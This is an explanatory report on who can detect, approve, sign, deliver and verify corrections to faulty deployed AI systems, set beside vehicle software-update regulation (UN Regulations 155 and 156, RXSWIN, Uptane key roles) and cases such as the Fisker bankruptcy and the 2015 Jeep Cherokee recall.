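# Who can correct a deployed AI system after a fault is found

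## What has to happen between finding a fault and correcting it?

A fault is any behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in use that is unsafe, unlawful or contrary to the system's intended function, whatever its cause. To correct a fault, somebody has to notice it, have the right to act on it, hold the part that needs changing, and get the changed part to every place where the system runs. For AI systems, these abilities often belong to different organisations. Cars are a useful comparison because carmakers have faced a similar problem for longer, under public rules on who may change a vehicle's software and who must approve the change.

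### The parts of an AI system and the firms behind them

The core of an AI system is a model, a program that takes an input such as a question and produces an output such as an answer. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This learning produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the weights repeatedly using examples. In ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty line in the source code, which is a set of instructions that a person can read, but weights have no such lines.

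People rarely use a model on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which adds components such as a user interface or content filters. One common component is the system prompt, standing written instructions that the model receives with each user's request. Another is a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A system that can carry out a task over several steps, using its own tools and access rights, is an agent.

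A system prompt is only text, but editing it can change a product substantially, even when the model's weights stay the same. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic used the system prompt to limit how wordy its programming assistant, Claude Code, could be, and InfoQ (2026) reported that the limit made the assistant's work worse.

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines terms for the firms involved. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A downstream provider builds a system around a model, whether the model is its own or another company's.

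### An insurer's claims assistant

Suppose a software firm builds an AI assistant and sells it to a home insurer, which uses it to assess claims. The firm has no model of its own, so the assistant sends each claim to a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's servers. The insurer is the deployer, the software firm is the downstream provider, and a third company is the model provider. One week the assistant starts rejecting valid claims because it treats photographs of paper receipts as missing evidence.

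Much of this example is ordinary. The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, and EIOPA reported that they relied heavily on outside suppliers. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 27% used existing models unchanged, while 21% trained them further on their own data. The example goes somewhat beyond current practice, because most applications were still trials, and those in regular use included chatbots that give information about claims rather than reject them.

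The insurer learns of the fault when customers complain and staff who reopen the files find the receipts. But it cannot change the model, because the weights are on another company's servers.

The model's developer can change the weights, but does not see the fault. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs for business customers by default for up to 30 days to police misuse, and these may include requests and answers. Eligible customers can choose an arrangement, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), under which OpenAI keeps neither requests nor answers and its staff cannot review them. Automated checks still run, and can raise an alert about suspected misuse or an agent that exceeds its authority, but they would probably not flag a politely worded rejection of a storm-damage claim. Even an engineer who could read the full exchange would need to know the insurer's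 policy terms, and how its staff normally treat receipts, to recognise the answer as wrong.

The software firm between the model's supplier and the assistant's users controls the system prompt and the assistant's code, but it may not know whether either caused the fault. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology executive, points out in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems* that a supplier's model update can change a product even when the product's maker has released no new code. Each company may then hold only some of the records needed to explain the change.

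### Stop, rollback, correction and recall

Four different responses are open to these firms, and people often run them together.

A stop halts or restricts the system so that the fault does no more harm. The insurer could prevent the assistant from rejecting claims and send every doubtful file to its staff. It could do this within the hour and without anyone's help, but the assistant would still have the fault.

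A rollback returns the system to an earlier version that did not show the fault. Anthropic rolled back the instruction in Claude Code on 20 April 2026, according to index.vn, after its first tests had shown no harm but broader tests found a 3% drop in code quality. Rollback works only if the old version still exists and still works with everything around it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a recovery procedure, tested beforehand, that covers the earlier settings, the versions of connected tools and any stored memory. It adds that some side effects cannot be reversed. In the insurer's case, the rejection letters have already gone out, and some customers will have paid for repairs themselves or given up. Restoring the old version of the assistant does not reopen their files, so the insurer has to find and reassess them.

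A correction is a change meant to remove the fault, or prevent its effects, while the system stays in use. The software firm might add a sentence to the system prompt stating that a photographed receipt counts as evidence. The model's developer might train the model further on examples of such receipts.

A recall is a formal declaration that a product is defective, with a duty to fix the defect. A carmaker might declare a defect in its driving software and repair every affected car with an over-the-air update, sent through a data connection so that owners don't have to visit a workshop. Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, however, the recall of an AI system is any measure aimed at returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. This definition doesn't include repair, so a recall of the claims assistant under the Act would be closer to stopping it than to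 fixing it.

### The eight steps of a correction

A correction that reaches users and holds up passes through eight steps, each with its own requirements.

| Step | What it requires | Who has it in the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn of the fault | Information: the system's outputs, and knowledge of what the right output would have been | The insurer |
| 2. Decide to act | Authority over the system, from ownership, contract or law | Each firm, for its own part |
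| 3. Build the change | The part at fault (prompt, source code or weights) and examples of the fault | The software firm for prompt and code, the developer for weights |
| 4. Approve it | Test results, and authority to release the change | Each firm, for its own change |
| 5. Sign it | A signing key | Whichever firm publishes the changed file |
| 6. Deliver it to every running copy | A connection, and knowledge of where the copies are | The developer for the model, the software firm for the assistant |
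| 7. Verify that it worked | The cases that failed before, and access to the changed system | The insurer has the cases, the other two firms have the technical access |
| 8. Allow return to service | Evidence from step 7, and authority to lift the stop | The insurer |

Outsiders often notice a fault before the organisation responsible does. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from a public database of AI failures. The organisations' own monitoring had detected 24 of them, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the other 456. That 95% surely overstates the outsiders' share of all faults, since a fault that a company finds and quietly repairs seldom enters a public database, and the study classified the reports largely by automated keyword search. Even a developer that runs its own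 model can be slow to detect a problem its users have noticed. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had not captured the problem users were reporting, and that its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the exchanges they needed to reproduce it.

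The decision to act depends partly on whose interests it affects. The insurer may switch off its own assistant whenever it likes, but a change to the model affects all the developer's customers, so the developer may reasonably hesitate to retrain it for the sake of one insurer's receipts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, sketches a division of labour for security incidents that would also suit this case. Deployers disable affected applications and coordinate with providers, while providers retrain models, revoke access or restore a version they know to be safe. The agenda presents this as guidance that organisations could still develop.

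To build the change, the developer again needs information from the insurer. Retraining the model requires examples of wrongly rejected claims, which contain the names, addresses and finances of the insurer's customers. The insurer may not be free to share these examples. OpenAI, for example, does not train on business customers' data unless those customers explicitly agree.

To approve a release, someone with authority reviews the test results and accepts responsibility for it. Some changes to a car's software also need approval from a public authority. In the insurer's case, each firm approves its own work, and the insurer may learn of a new model version only by noticing its effects. Bouzoukas recommends that company boards decide in advance who approves a supplier's change, who can pause it and how fast the company can roll it back. On this view, a company without advance notice of changes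 and a quick way to reverse them should not yet consider its dependence on the supplier under control.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature protects a change on its way from the publisher to the machine that will run it. This matters because a forged update could do more damage than the original fault. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, sets out approved techniques.

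The publisher creates a pair of matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The private key, which is the signing key of step 5, must stay secret, but the publisher can give the public key to anyone. In most of the approved techniques, the publisher then runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length called the digest. Finding two different files with the same digest is infeasible in practice, so the digest can identify the file. The publisher computes the signature from the digest and the private key, and sends it with the file.

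The receiving machine calculates the digest of the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that digest. The check fails if anyone altered the file on the way or signed it with a different private key.

A valid signature therefore shows that the file is unaltered and that the signer held a certain private key, but not who the signer was. NIST gives the example of a person who creates a valid pair of keys, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. The remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted third party vouches that a public key belongs to a named owner. Even then, a thief who has copied the private key can produce signatures that pass the check. An old version with a known fault also still carries its valid signature, so a machine that checks nothing else might accept it as an update. Nor does a valid signature show that a change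 is an improvement, since the software firm could sign a new version of the assistant that rejects even more claims.

When the developer hosts the model, the insurer has no file to check. It receives answers over an encrypted connection, which can confirm that they come from the developer's servers but does not by itself show which version of the model produced them.

### Delivery, verification and return to service

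A correction is easier to deliver when the developer hosts the model, because the developer controls the machines. Even then, the running copies may be spread across several different installations. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips from different makers, and one of the 2025 bugs affected only one family, as Willison noted. A company that releases an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, does not control the copies.

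*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people concerned. The developer can establish in its own tests that the retrained model reads photographed receipts correctly. Only the insurer can find out whether customers with valid claims now get paid, by running the whole assistant on real files.

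The trial also needs enough claims, because a handful of successes is weak evidence that the correction worked. Suppose the corrected assistant still wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 valid claims. If the errors are independent, a trial on 50 valid claims has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of showing no wrong rejections. With 150 valid claims, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 5%.

Return to service is the decision to let a stopped system run again, together with the evidence for that decision. The insurer makes the decision, but part of its evidence depends on what the other two firms choose to tell it. When one company controls most of the steps, the process can end quickly and informally. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the 2025 incident, the company reported on 12 September that it had deployed remedies and was monitoring them, and it closed the incident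 on 17 September. The service had stayed up throughout, and Anthropic itself judged that the remedies had worked.

The three firms in the insurer's case could cover all eight steps between them if their contracts required them to share files, test results and notice of changes. Real firms may not have such contracts, and the steps may not divide so neatly among them. For any deployed system, it therefore matters which organisation is responsible for each step and whether any step is unassigned.

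## Who may change the software in a car, and who must approve it?

In the insurer's case, each firm approves its own changes. A carmaker in Europe or Japan can do the same for many software updates, but if an update alters something that a public authority approved before the car went on sale, the authority must approve the change too.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, an authority approves a vehicle design before the carmaker sells vehicles built to it. The carmaker submits documents and a sample vehicle, and the authority or its appointed testing organisation checks both. The carmaker may then sell any number of vehicles that match the approved type. European Union law works this way for ordinary cars, but the type-approval regulation published by EUR-Lex (2024) lets manufacturers seek approval for a single vehicle in special cases, such as racing cars and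 certain prototypes.

Many of the technical requirements come from regulations adopted at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply these regulations recognise one another's approvals, so a carmaker doesn't have to repeat the tests in each one.

The United States has no type approval. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator may test vehicles and act against defects afterwards. An American carmaker can therefore release new driving software without waiting for an authority to check it.

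Type approval originally covered a car as it left the factory, but a software update can change how a car steers or brakes two years after its owner bought it. UN Regulation 156 covers these updates. Zastrow (2021), in *UN Regulation 156 Software Update & Software Updates Management System*, says its objective is to ensure that a vehicle's software complies, and continues to comply, with the type approval. Zastrow worked for the carmaker Stellantis and chaired the technical committee of OICA, the international carmakers' association.

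UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) entered into force in January 2021, and the EU made it compulsory in stages. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) applied it from July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers use software to change approved characteristics after registration. It has applied to all new types since July 2024 and to all new complete vehicles since July 2026. Vehicles finished in several stages, such as a van body built on another firm's chassis, have until July 2029. Once the regulation applies to a new type, national authorities must refuse to approve that type if it doesn't comply. They must also refuse to register new vehicles that don't comply, from July 2026 for complete vehicles and from July 2029 for those finished in several stages.

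### The certificate for the update process

Before it can obtain type approval under Regulation 156, a carmaker needs a certificate for its software update management system, the processes it uses to plan, document and deliver updates. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* reproduces the regulation's English text, which sets out how a carmaker gets and keeps the certificate.

The carmaker submits a description of its processes and signs a declaration that they are in place and that it will maintain them. It must then demonstrate them to the approval authority. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this differs greatly from its work on conventional vehicle rules, because it audits a management system and interviews the people involved. The approval authority or its testing organisation also tests a vehicle of the type to check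 that the carmaker has put the documented measures into practice.

The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can renew it for another three after a positive assessment. The authority may check compliance at any time and may withdraw the certificate if the carmaker no longer meets the requirements. The carmaker must report any change that affects the certificate's relevance. Existing type approvals remain valid if the certificate expires, so expiry affects the carmaker's future models more than cars already on the road.

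Regulation 156 lists the processes a carmaker needs but leaves their design largely to the company. ISO 24089, an international standard on software update engineering for road vehicles, gives more detail. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest applicable standard. UNECE's interpretation document for Regulation 156 also refers to it, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes that document as non-mandatory guidance. A carmaker can therefore use ISO 24089 to support its case in the audit, but it still needs the authority's certificate.

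### How a carmaker decides whether an update needs approval

The authority does not examine every update. It examines the process by which the carmaker decides which updates the authority needs to see.

For each update, the carmaker must check whether it would affect an approved system. The carmaker considers whether the entries in the approval documents would still be correct and whether the original test results would still cover the changed car. It also checks whether the update adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or inactive at approval, and whether the update affects any other system the car needs to operate safely.

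For each update, the carmaker must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, which of these have type approval, and whether the carmaker asked an authority to approve the change. The carmaker must also record how and under what conditions the update may be installed, and confirm that it passed verification and validation. In a separate list, the carmaker must identify the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software. The carmaker therefore has to know which vehicles run the software, which is also necessary for delivering any correction.

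When a modification affects the approved type, the carmaker notifies the authority. Under paragraph 8 of Regulation 156, the authority can accept that the modified type still complies or require a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. The other UN vehicle regulations, such as those on steering and braking, have similar procedures for their own approvals.

These rules give the carmaker considerable discretion. If it wrongly concludes that an update has no effect on an approved system, the authority may never see the update before release. The authority could discover the mistake later by asking for the carmaker's records, but the records don't prevent it.

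### The RXSWIN, and two updates to the same car

A car's software changes too often for an inspector to compare every file with the approval documents. Regulation 156 therefore provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, that represents all the software relevant to approval under one regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number. Steering falls under UN Regulation 79, so the number for steering software is R79SWIN.

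The carmaker assigns the number and keeps a register of the software versions behind it, before and after each update. The register also holds data, such as hash values, for checking that the files have not been altered. Anyone with suitable equipment can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port. If the carmaker does not store the number on the vehicle, the software versions must be readable instead, and the carmaker must declare to the authority which approvals they belong to.

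Suppose a car's lane-keeping system stops steering too early in bends. The carmaker writes a correction that lets the system steer harder, which raises the sideways acceleration above the level for which the carmaker sought approval. The old tests no longer cover the car, so the carmaker needs an extension to the approval.

Zastrow's slides illustrate such a change with example numbers. The original steering certificate is 00322, extension 00, and the approved software is R79SWIN 0023. After approving the change, the authority issues extension 01, and the new software becomes R79SWIN 0024. The carmaker informs the approval authorities that version 0024 is authorised for cars already on the road, and owners can then install it. At the car's next periodic inspection, the inspector can check whether the car's software number is authorised.

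Now suppose that the same carmaker only rearranges the radio menu.

| | Lane-keeping update | Radio menu update |
|---|---|---|
| Do the original approval tests still cover the car? | No | Yes |
| Who approves the change? | The carmaker and the authority | The carmaker |
| What happens to the R79SWIN? | 0023 becomes 0024 | It stays 0023 |
| What does the carmaker record? | The effect on steering and the request for approval | The finding that no approved system is affected |
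| When can the carmaker release it? | After the authority extends the approval | After its own tests |

Some changes to a screen are riskier than this one. EU type approval covers the identification of controls, warning lights and indicators, so an update that redraws a warning symbol could need approval. The carmaker also has to check how the updated system depends on other systems, because a faulty menu might slow down a computer that also displays safety warnings.

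The RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. A carmaker might fix a programming error in the lane-keeping software without altering any approved characteristic, and two cars could then have the same R79SWIN but different code. An investigator would need the software versions as well as the R79SWIN to find out which car has the fix.

### What the car itself must be able to do

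Regulation 156 also sets requirements for the vehicle. The carmaker must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates so that the car is reasonably safe from forged or damaged ones. It must also protect the RXSWIN or the software version numbers from unauthorised changes. Otherwise someone could install different software and leave the approved number in place.

If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which is an operating mode without unreasonable risk. An update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails.

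This recovery function only covers updates that fail to install. A faulty lane-keeping update may install correctly and then make the car steer badly. The carmaker would then need to send out the earlier version, or a new correction, as a further update.

If installing an update could affect safety, the car must first use technical means to ensure that it is in a suitable state. If installing it while driving may be unsafe, the carmaker must show how it will prevent anyone from driving the car, or from using functions that could interfere with the update, during installation. Updates that need skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, may proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process.

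Before an update is installed, the carmaker must be able to tell the user what it is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during installation. Afterwards, the carmaker must be able to report whether the update succeeded. The "user" can be the driver, the owner, a fleet manager's employee or an authorised technician, so a person driving a company car may not get the message.

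### Monitoring for attacks after sale

UN Regulation 155 requires another certificate, for the carmaker's cybersecurity management system. Some duties under the regulation continue for as long as the cars are in use.

The carmaker must monitor its vehicles for attacks, new threats and vulnerabilities, and judge whether the existing protections still work against them. If a threat needs a response, the carmaker must deal with it within a reasonable time, though the regulation doesn't specify a number of days. At least once a year it must report its monitoring results to the approval authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections are still effective. The authority can require it to repair protections that don't work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

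Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, as the Vehicle Certification Agency notes, but they must show that they manage the risks from their suppliers.

This regulation concerns attacks, so it would not require the carmaker to search for the lane-keeping fault in the example, which no attacker caused. If criminals found a way to trigger the same steering behaviour remotely, the duties to monitor, respond and report would all apply. The public reporting system for security problems in cars therefore doesn't automatically cover every other fault in their software.

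### The unsettled points in 2026

In November 2025, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, reports that 42 of the 43 parties present voted in favour and none voted against. The European Commission's *Proposal for a COUNCIL DECISION on the position to be taken* (2025) states that such amendments enter into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months of notification. That period probably ended in mid-2026 for the 01 series.

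The original regulation in some cases allowed vehicle types without an RXSWIN. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 01 series makes the number mandatory for software updates after registration. But the number identifies software approved under another regulation, such as the one on steering, and many such regulations don't yet have rules for it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to add such rules to 13 regulations, including those on braking, steering and emergency braking. The UN working party responsible, GRVA, discussed the plan in September 2026 and carried an amended version over to its next session. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), OICA had been sceptical since February, doubting the value of adding provisions to each regulation and warning of circular references to Regulation 156.

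According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has asked whether a carmaker may make an approval-relevant update at all under a regulation that lacks the RXSWIN rules. It has also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval can see the carmaker's register. If they can't, an authority in a country where the car is driven may be able to read the car's RXSWIN but not look up the software it identifies.

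Governments and carmakers have also debated how to handle numbers that are not stored in the car. In September 2026, Japan proposed dropping the duty to declare every new software version to the authority and requiring only a declaration of which versions are linked to which numbers. Its proposal of 20 November kept the duty to declare every new version and also required the link to be declared.

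Approving software changes is harder for older cars, since the original approval may date from a production line that has closed. A fault may appear years after the last car of a type was built, and the carmaker will still need a legal way to change the approved software. The pending amendments would treat production as continuing, for approval purposes, if the carmaker intends to seek further extensions for software updates. They would also allow a separate approval for the software of cars already registered, when the rules or the hardware for new cars have since changed. The Netherlands expressed concerns in September about discontinued vehicles and multiple approvals.

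There is also a dispute over which authority should be in charge. A carmaker can currently get its management-system certificate from one country's authority and its type approval from another's. Germany reported that one such case made assessment and enforcement difficult, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed amending UN Regulations 155 and 156 to require the same authority to issue both. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) gives their reasons as a complete assessment and clearer reporting duties.

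The UK had itself pointed out in April that a management system covers a carmaker's whole organisation, and that the rule would have large consequences for companies that use several approval authorities. Three industry associations, including OICA, opposed the proposal in September, arguing that several authorities would end up approving the same system. They suggested letting authorities agree to accept one another's certificates and document the agreement. The UN expert group on cybersecurity and software updates discussed the proposal on 3 September without reaching consensus.

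The governments have the better argument on enforcement. An authority that approved a car's steering but did not audit the company's update process has to rely on another authority to find out that the process has failed and to withdraw the certificate. The industry's alternative could work if the agreement also required the authorities to share reports and audit findings. Accepting the certificate without this requirement would not solve the German problem.

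### China's rules on remote updates and recalls

China also regulates the update process and the vehicle. Its mandatory national standard GB 44496-2024, on software updates for vehicles, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. A notice issued in February 2025 by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation requires carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before carrying them out. The notice also forbids carmakers to use such updates to conceal defects.

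Under an earlier notice from the market regulator, issued in November 2020, a carmaker that uses an over-the-air update to remove a defect must file a recall plan. If the update doesn't remove the defect, or creates a new one, the carmaker must carry out another recall.

China's notices deal more directly than Regulation 156 with the risk that a carmaker might repair a dangerous defect without declaring it. Under Regulation 156, the information for users could include whether an update is for a recall, but the regulation's main purpose is to keep the car in line with its approval.

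### Urgent fixes

Prior approval can delay a correction that drivers need quickly. The approval and update provisions of Regulation 156, in paragraphs 1 to 8, contain no faster procedure for emergencies and no deadline for the authority's decision. Their only reference to urgency is that the update notice may tell the user how critical the update is.

The delay affects only some urgent updates. A carmaker can close a security hole in the car's internet connection without asking the authority if the change leaves all approved characteristics as they were. If an urgent fix does alter approved behaviour, the authority may accept it based on the documents, without a new test report. The wait is likely to be longest when the fix changes how the car steers or brakes and the old tests no longer apply.

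Suppose attackers can interfere with a car's steering, and the only reliable remedy also changes the steering's approved behaviour. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to respond within a reasonable time, but the type-approval rules require it to wait for an extension of the approval. Article 14 of the EU's type-approval regulation also requires manufacturers to take corrective measures immediately when their vehicles don't conform, but it provides no separate approval route for corrected software.

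There is still a reason to wait for approval: an over-the-air update can reach a whole fleet within days, so a hasty change to the steering could put far more drivers at risk than the original fault. Regulation 156 has no emergency procedure for shortening the delay while keeping the check. Such a procedure could, for example, allow a temporary release to a limited number of cars while the authority reviews the test results.

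The carmaker cannot always avoid the delay by switching off the faulty function remotely. Regulation 156 also requires it to assess whether an update disables a function defined in legislation. Switching off an optional comfort feature may present no difficulty, but the EU requires emergency lane keeping in new cars, so disabling that system remotely could need approval. While the carmaker waits for approval, it can warn owners, who can switch off many driver-assistance functions themselves.

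## How does a car check an update, and what must suppliers provide?

An approved correction still has to reach the right cars, and each car must be able to reject a forged update. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect their updates but lets them choose the method. The simplest method would be to sign every update with a single key and store the matching public key in every car. But anyone who stole the signing key could install any software in any of the cars, and a carmaker that lost it could no longer send them updates.

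Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, divides this power among several keys. A working group began writing the standard in 2018 and published it in July 2019. It is now a Linux Foundation project, and version 2.1.0 came out in June 2023.

### Two repositories and four roles

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, which run the brakes, the radio and other systems. The software file for a control unit is called an image. Uptane requires two repositories, which are servers with separate keys. The image repository holds the images and signed descriptions of them. People manage it and change it fairly rarely. The director repository selects the images each car should install. It runs automatically and signs instructions on demand, so the keys it uses every day must be on a connected machine, where they are easier to steal.

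To update, a car sends the director repository a signed list of the software in its control units. The director compares the list with its database, works out which images the car needs and whether they are compatible, and signs an instruction for that car. One control unit, the primary, then looks up each image in the image repository and accepts it only if both repositories have signed the same file name, length and hash.

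Each repository divides the signing among four roles, each a person or machine that signs one kind of file with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid public keys for all four roles | Use of unknown or revoked keys |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image | Forged or altered software |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the targets files released together | Mixing files from different releases |
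| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot | Passing off an old release as the current one |

Each signed file also has a version number and an expiry date, so a car can refuse a file that has expired or is older than the one it already has.

### How many keys must sign

The root file also sets a threshold for each role, so cars accept a file only if it carries signatures from at least *t* of the role's *n* keys. A thief must then steal *t* keys to forge a file, and the carmaker can lose up to *n* − *t* keys and still sign.

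Suppose a carmaker has five root keys and requires signatures from three. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains at least three is about 1 in 100,000. If keys are lost at the same rate, the carmaker has the same chance of losing three or more and being locked out. Requiring all five signatures would make a successful theft even less likely, but the carmaker would then have about a 5% chance each year of being locked out by losing a key. These figures don't hold if all five keys are in the same safe, because the thefts or losses would no longer be independent.

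The root keys matter most because they can replace all the others. Uptane builds on TUF, a general framework for software updates. An early TUF specification hosted by Nmap, a network-scanning project, recommends storing the root key offline. The timestamp key may stay online so a machine can sign automatically.

### An attacker steals the director's keys

Suppose a car's brake unit runs release 7 of its software, and release 8 corrects a fault. An attacker breaks into the director repository and copies its targets, snapshot and timestamp keys. The root keys are offline, and the image repository is untouched. The attacker can now send cars instructions with valid director signatures.

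| What the attacker tries | What the car checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install a malicious brake program | Whether the image repository has signed the same file | The car rejects it |
| Install release 6, which is genuine but faulty | Whether the release number is lower than the current one | The car rejects it if the carmaker uses release counters |
| Install genuine steering software in the brake unit | Whether the image is meant for this hardware | The car rejects it if the image repository lists the hardware |
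| Install genuine brake and steering releases that don't work together | Whether each image is genuine and fits its unit | The car may install them |
| Withhold release 8 | Nothing, because no new image arrives | The car keeps the fault |

Uptane recommends release counters and hardware identifiers but does not require them. If a carmaker omits them, its cars could install old versions of software or software meant for other units.

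Some control units have too little computing power for all the checks. Uptane lets such a unit check only the director's targets file and rely on the primary to compare the two repositories. An attacker who had the director's keys and controlled the primary could therefore install a malicious program in that unit.

Withholding an update is harder to prevent. Expiry dates would normally expose an attacker who kept sending the same old files, but this attacker has the timestamp key and can sign files with new dates. The cars would keep receiving valid messages that list no new update until the carmaker revoked the stolen keys.

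### How the carmaker revokes the keys

1. The carmaker secures the director and creates new keys for it.
2. Its staff take the root keys out of storage and write a new root file, say version 43, that lists the new director keys in place of the stolen ones. Enough root keys must sign to meet the thresholds in both version 42 and version 43.
3. Each car that connects downloads version 43 and checks its signatures, version number and expiry date.
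4. The car deletes its old timestamp and snapshot files. The attacker may have given these files very high version numbers, which would make every later genuine file look out of date.
5. From then on, the car rejects instructions signed with the stolen keys.

A car that has missed several root files downloads them in order, because it uses the keys in each version to check the next. But a car with no connection doesn't receive the revocation. An attacker who can block a car's traffic may also hold back version 43, and the car would then trust version 42 until it expired. A short expiry period limits this risk, but staff must then take the root keys out of storage more often.

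Uptane is not designed to detect malicious code inserted before the image was signed. It also does not cover programming control units through the diagnostic port, a method many workshops use.

### When the rightful owner loses the keys

A carmaker can replace a lost director key in the same way as a stolen one. It can also replace one or two lost root keys out of five, because three are enough to sign a new root file. If it loses three, it can no longer produce a root file that the cars will accept. Updates can continue with the existing keys until the root file expires, after which the cars will reject them all. The carmaker would then have to reprogram the cars in workshops, if their hardware allows it.

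The rule that protects cars against thieves also prevents anyone without the old root keys from taking over their updates. If a carmaker closes, its successor needs those keys, the database of vehicles, people who understand the software, and someone to run the director, which has to sign new instructions for each car.

Fisker, a Californian electric car maker, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. It agreed to sell its roughly 3,000 remaining Ocean cars to American Lease, a New York leasing company. That October, Fisker told the buyer it could not move the cars' data to servers that Fisker did not own. American Lease objected in the bankruptcy court and later agreed to pay for continued access to the software and online services. Many owners who had bought their cars individually joined an association to organise parts, repairs and software support for themselves. The cars depended on servers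 that Fisker could no longer afford to run, and the keys were not the reported obstacle.

### What the carmaker needs from its suppliers

A carmaker may be unable to correct the software in its own cars, because it buys many control units from suppliers that write the software and often deliver only the finished program, without the source code. The carmaker can test, sign and send such a program, but has no practical way to change it. If the fault is in the supplier's code, the supplier has to build the correction.

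In Uptane, the image repository's targets role can delegate signing to a supplier for certain files and hardware only. For new brake software, for example, the supplier signs the image and sends it to the carmaker with its signed description. The carmaker adds both to the image repository, records which other software the image depends on or conflicts with, and updates the director's database. The carmaker can also require two signatures on the same image, such as one from the supplier's developers and one from its quality department. The director cannot delegate its own targets role, so a supplier cannot make a car install anything using only its own key.

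Delegating the authority to sign a fix doesn't oblige the supplier to write one. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to identify supplier risks and pass security requirements on to the suppliers concerned. The UN's guidance on the regulation suggests doing this through contracts.

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, describes what such an agreement should contain. The Vehicle Certification Agency refers carmakers to Clause 7 of the standard, which covers work shared between organisations. Under this clause, the carmaker and the supplier agree in writing which of them performs each cybersecurity activity. They name contacts, decide what information to share and set the date when security support ends. If a vulnerability needs action, they must also agree who will do what.

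The agreement is valuable mainly because the two companies make it before anything goes wrong. A supplier that has promised ten years of security fixes has less leverage to demand a new fee in year six. But the standard, like Regulation 155, covers only cybersecurity, so other faults need separate contract terms. The agreement also cannot secure a fix from a bankrupt supplier. A carmaker can reduce that risk by having a third party hold the source code and release it if the supplier fails, but its engineers would also need the supplier's development tools and test equipment.

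### The Jeep recall of 2015

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely take control of a Jeep Cherokee through its radio, which had its own mobile connection and was made by Harman, an American supplier. The two had been working with Fiat Chrysler for nearly nine months before they went public, according to *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, an advisory from the US government cybersecurity team ICS-CERT.

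Fiat Chrysler had known of a weakness for even longer. In a chronology for the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), its US company FCA US (2015) wrote that an outside security test had found the problem in January 2014. Someone had unintentionally left a communications port open, and the radio accepted commands through it without checking who had sent them. FCA US wrote that "the supplier" began work on improvements immediately. New 2015 models received the first improvements in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015, 18 months after the test.

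Fiat Chrysler did not initially plan a recall. On 15 July 2015 it told NHTSA that it would send a service bulletin to dealers and letters to customers, and it released the new software the next day. NHTSA asked for a formal recall on 21 July. The company filed one on 23 July but denied that the vulnerability was a defect in the legal sense. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the number of vehicles as 1,416,903.

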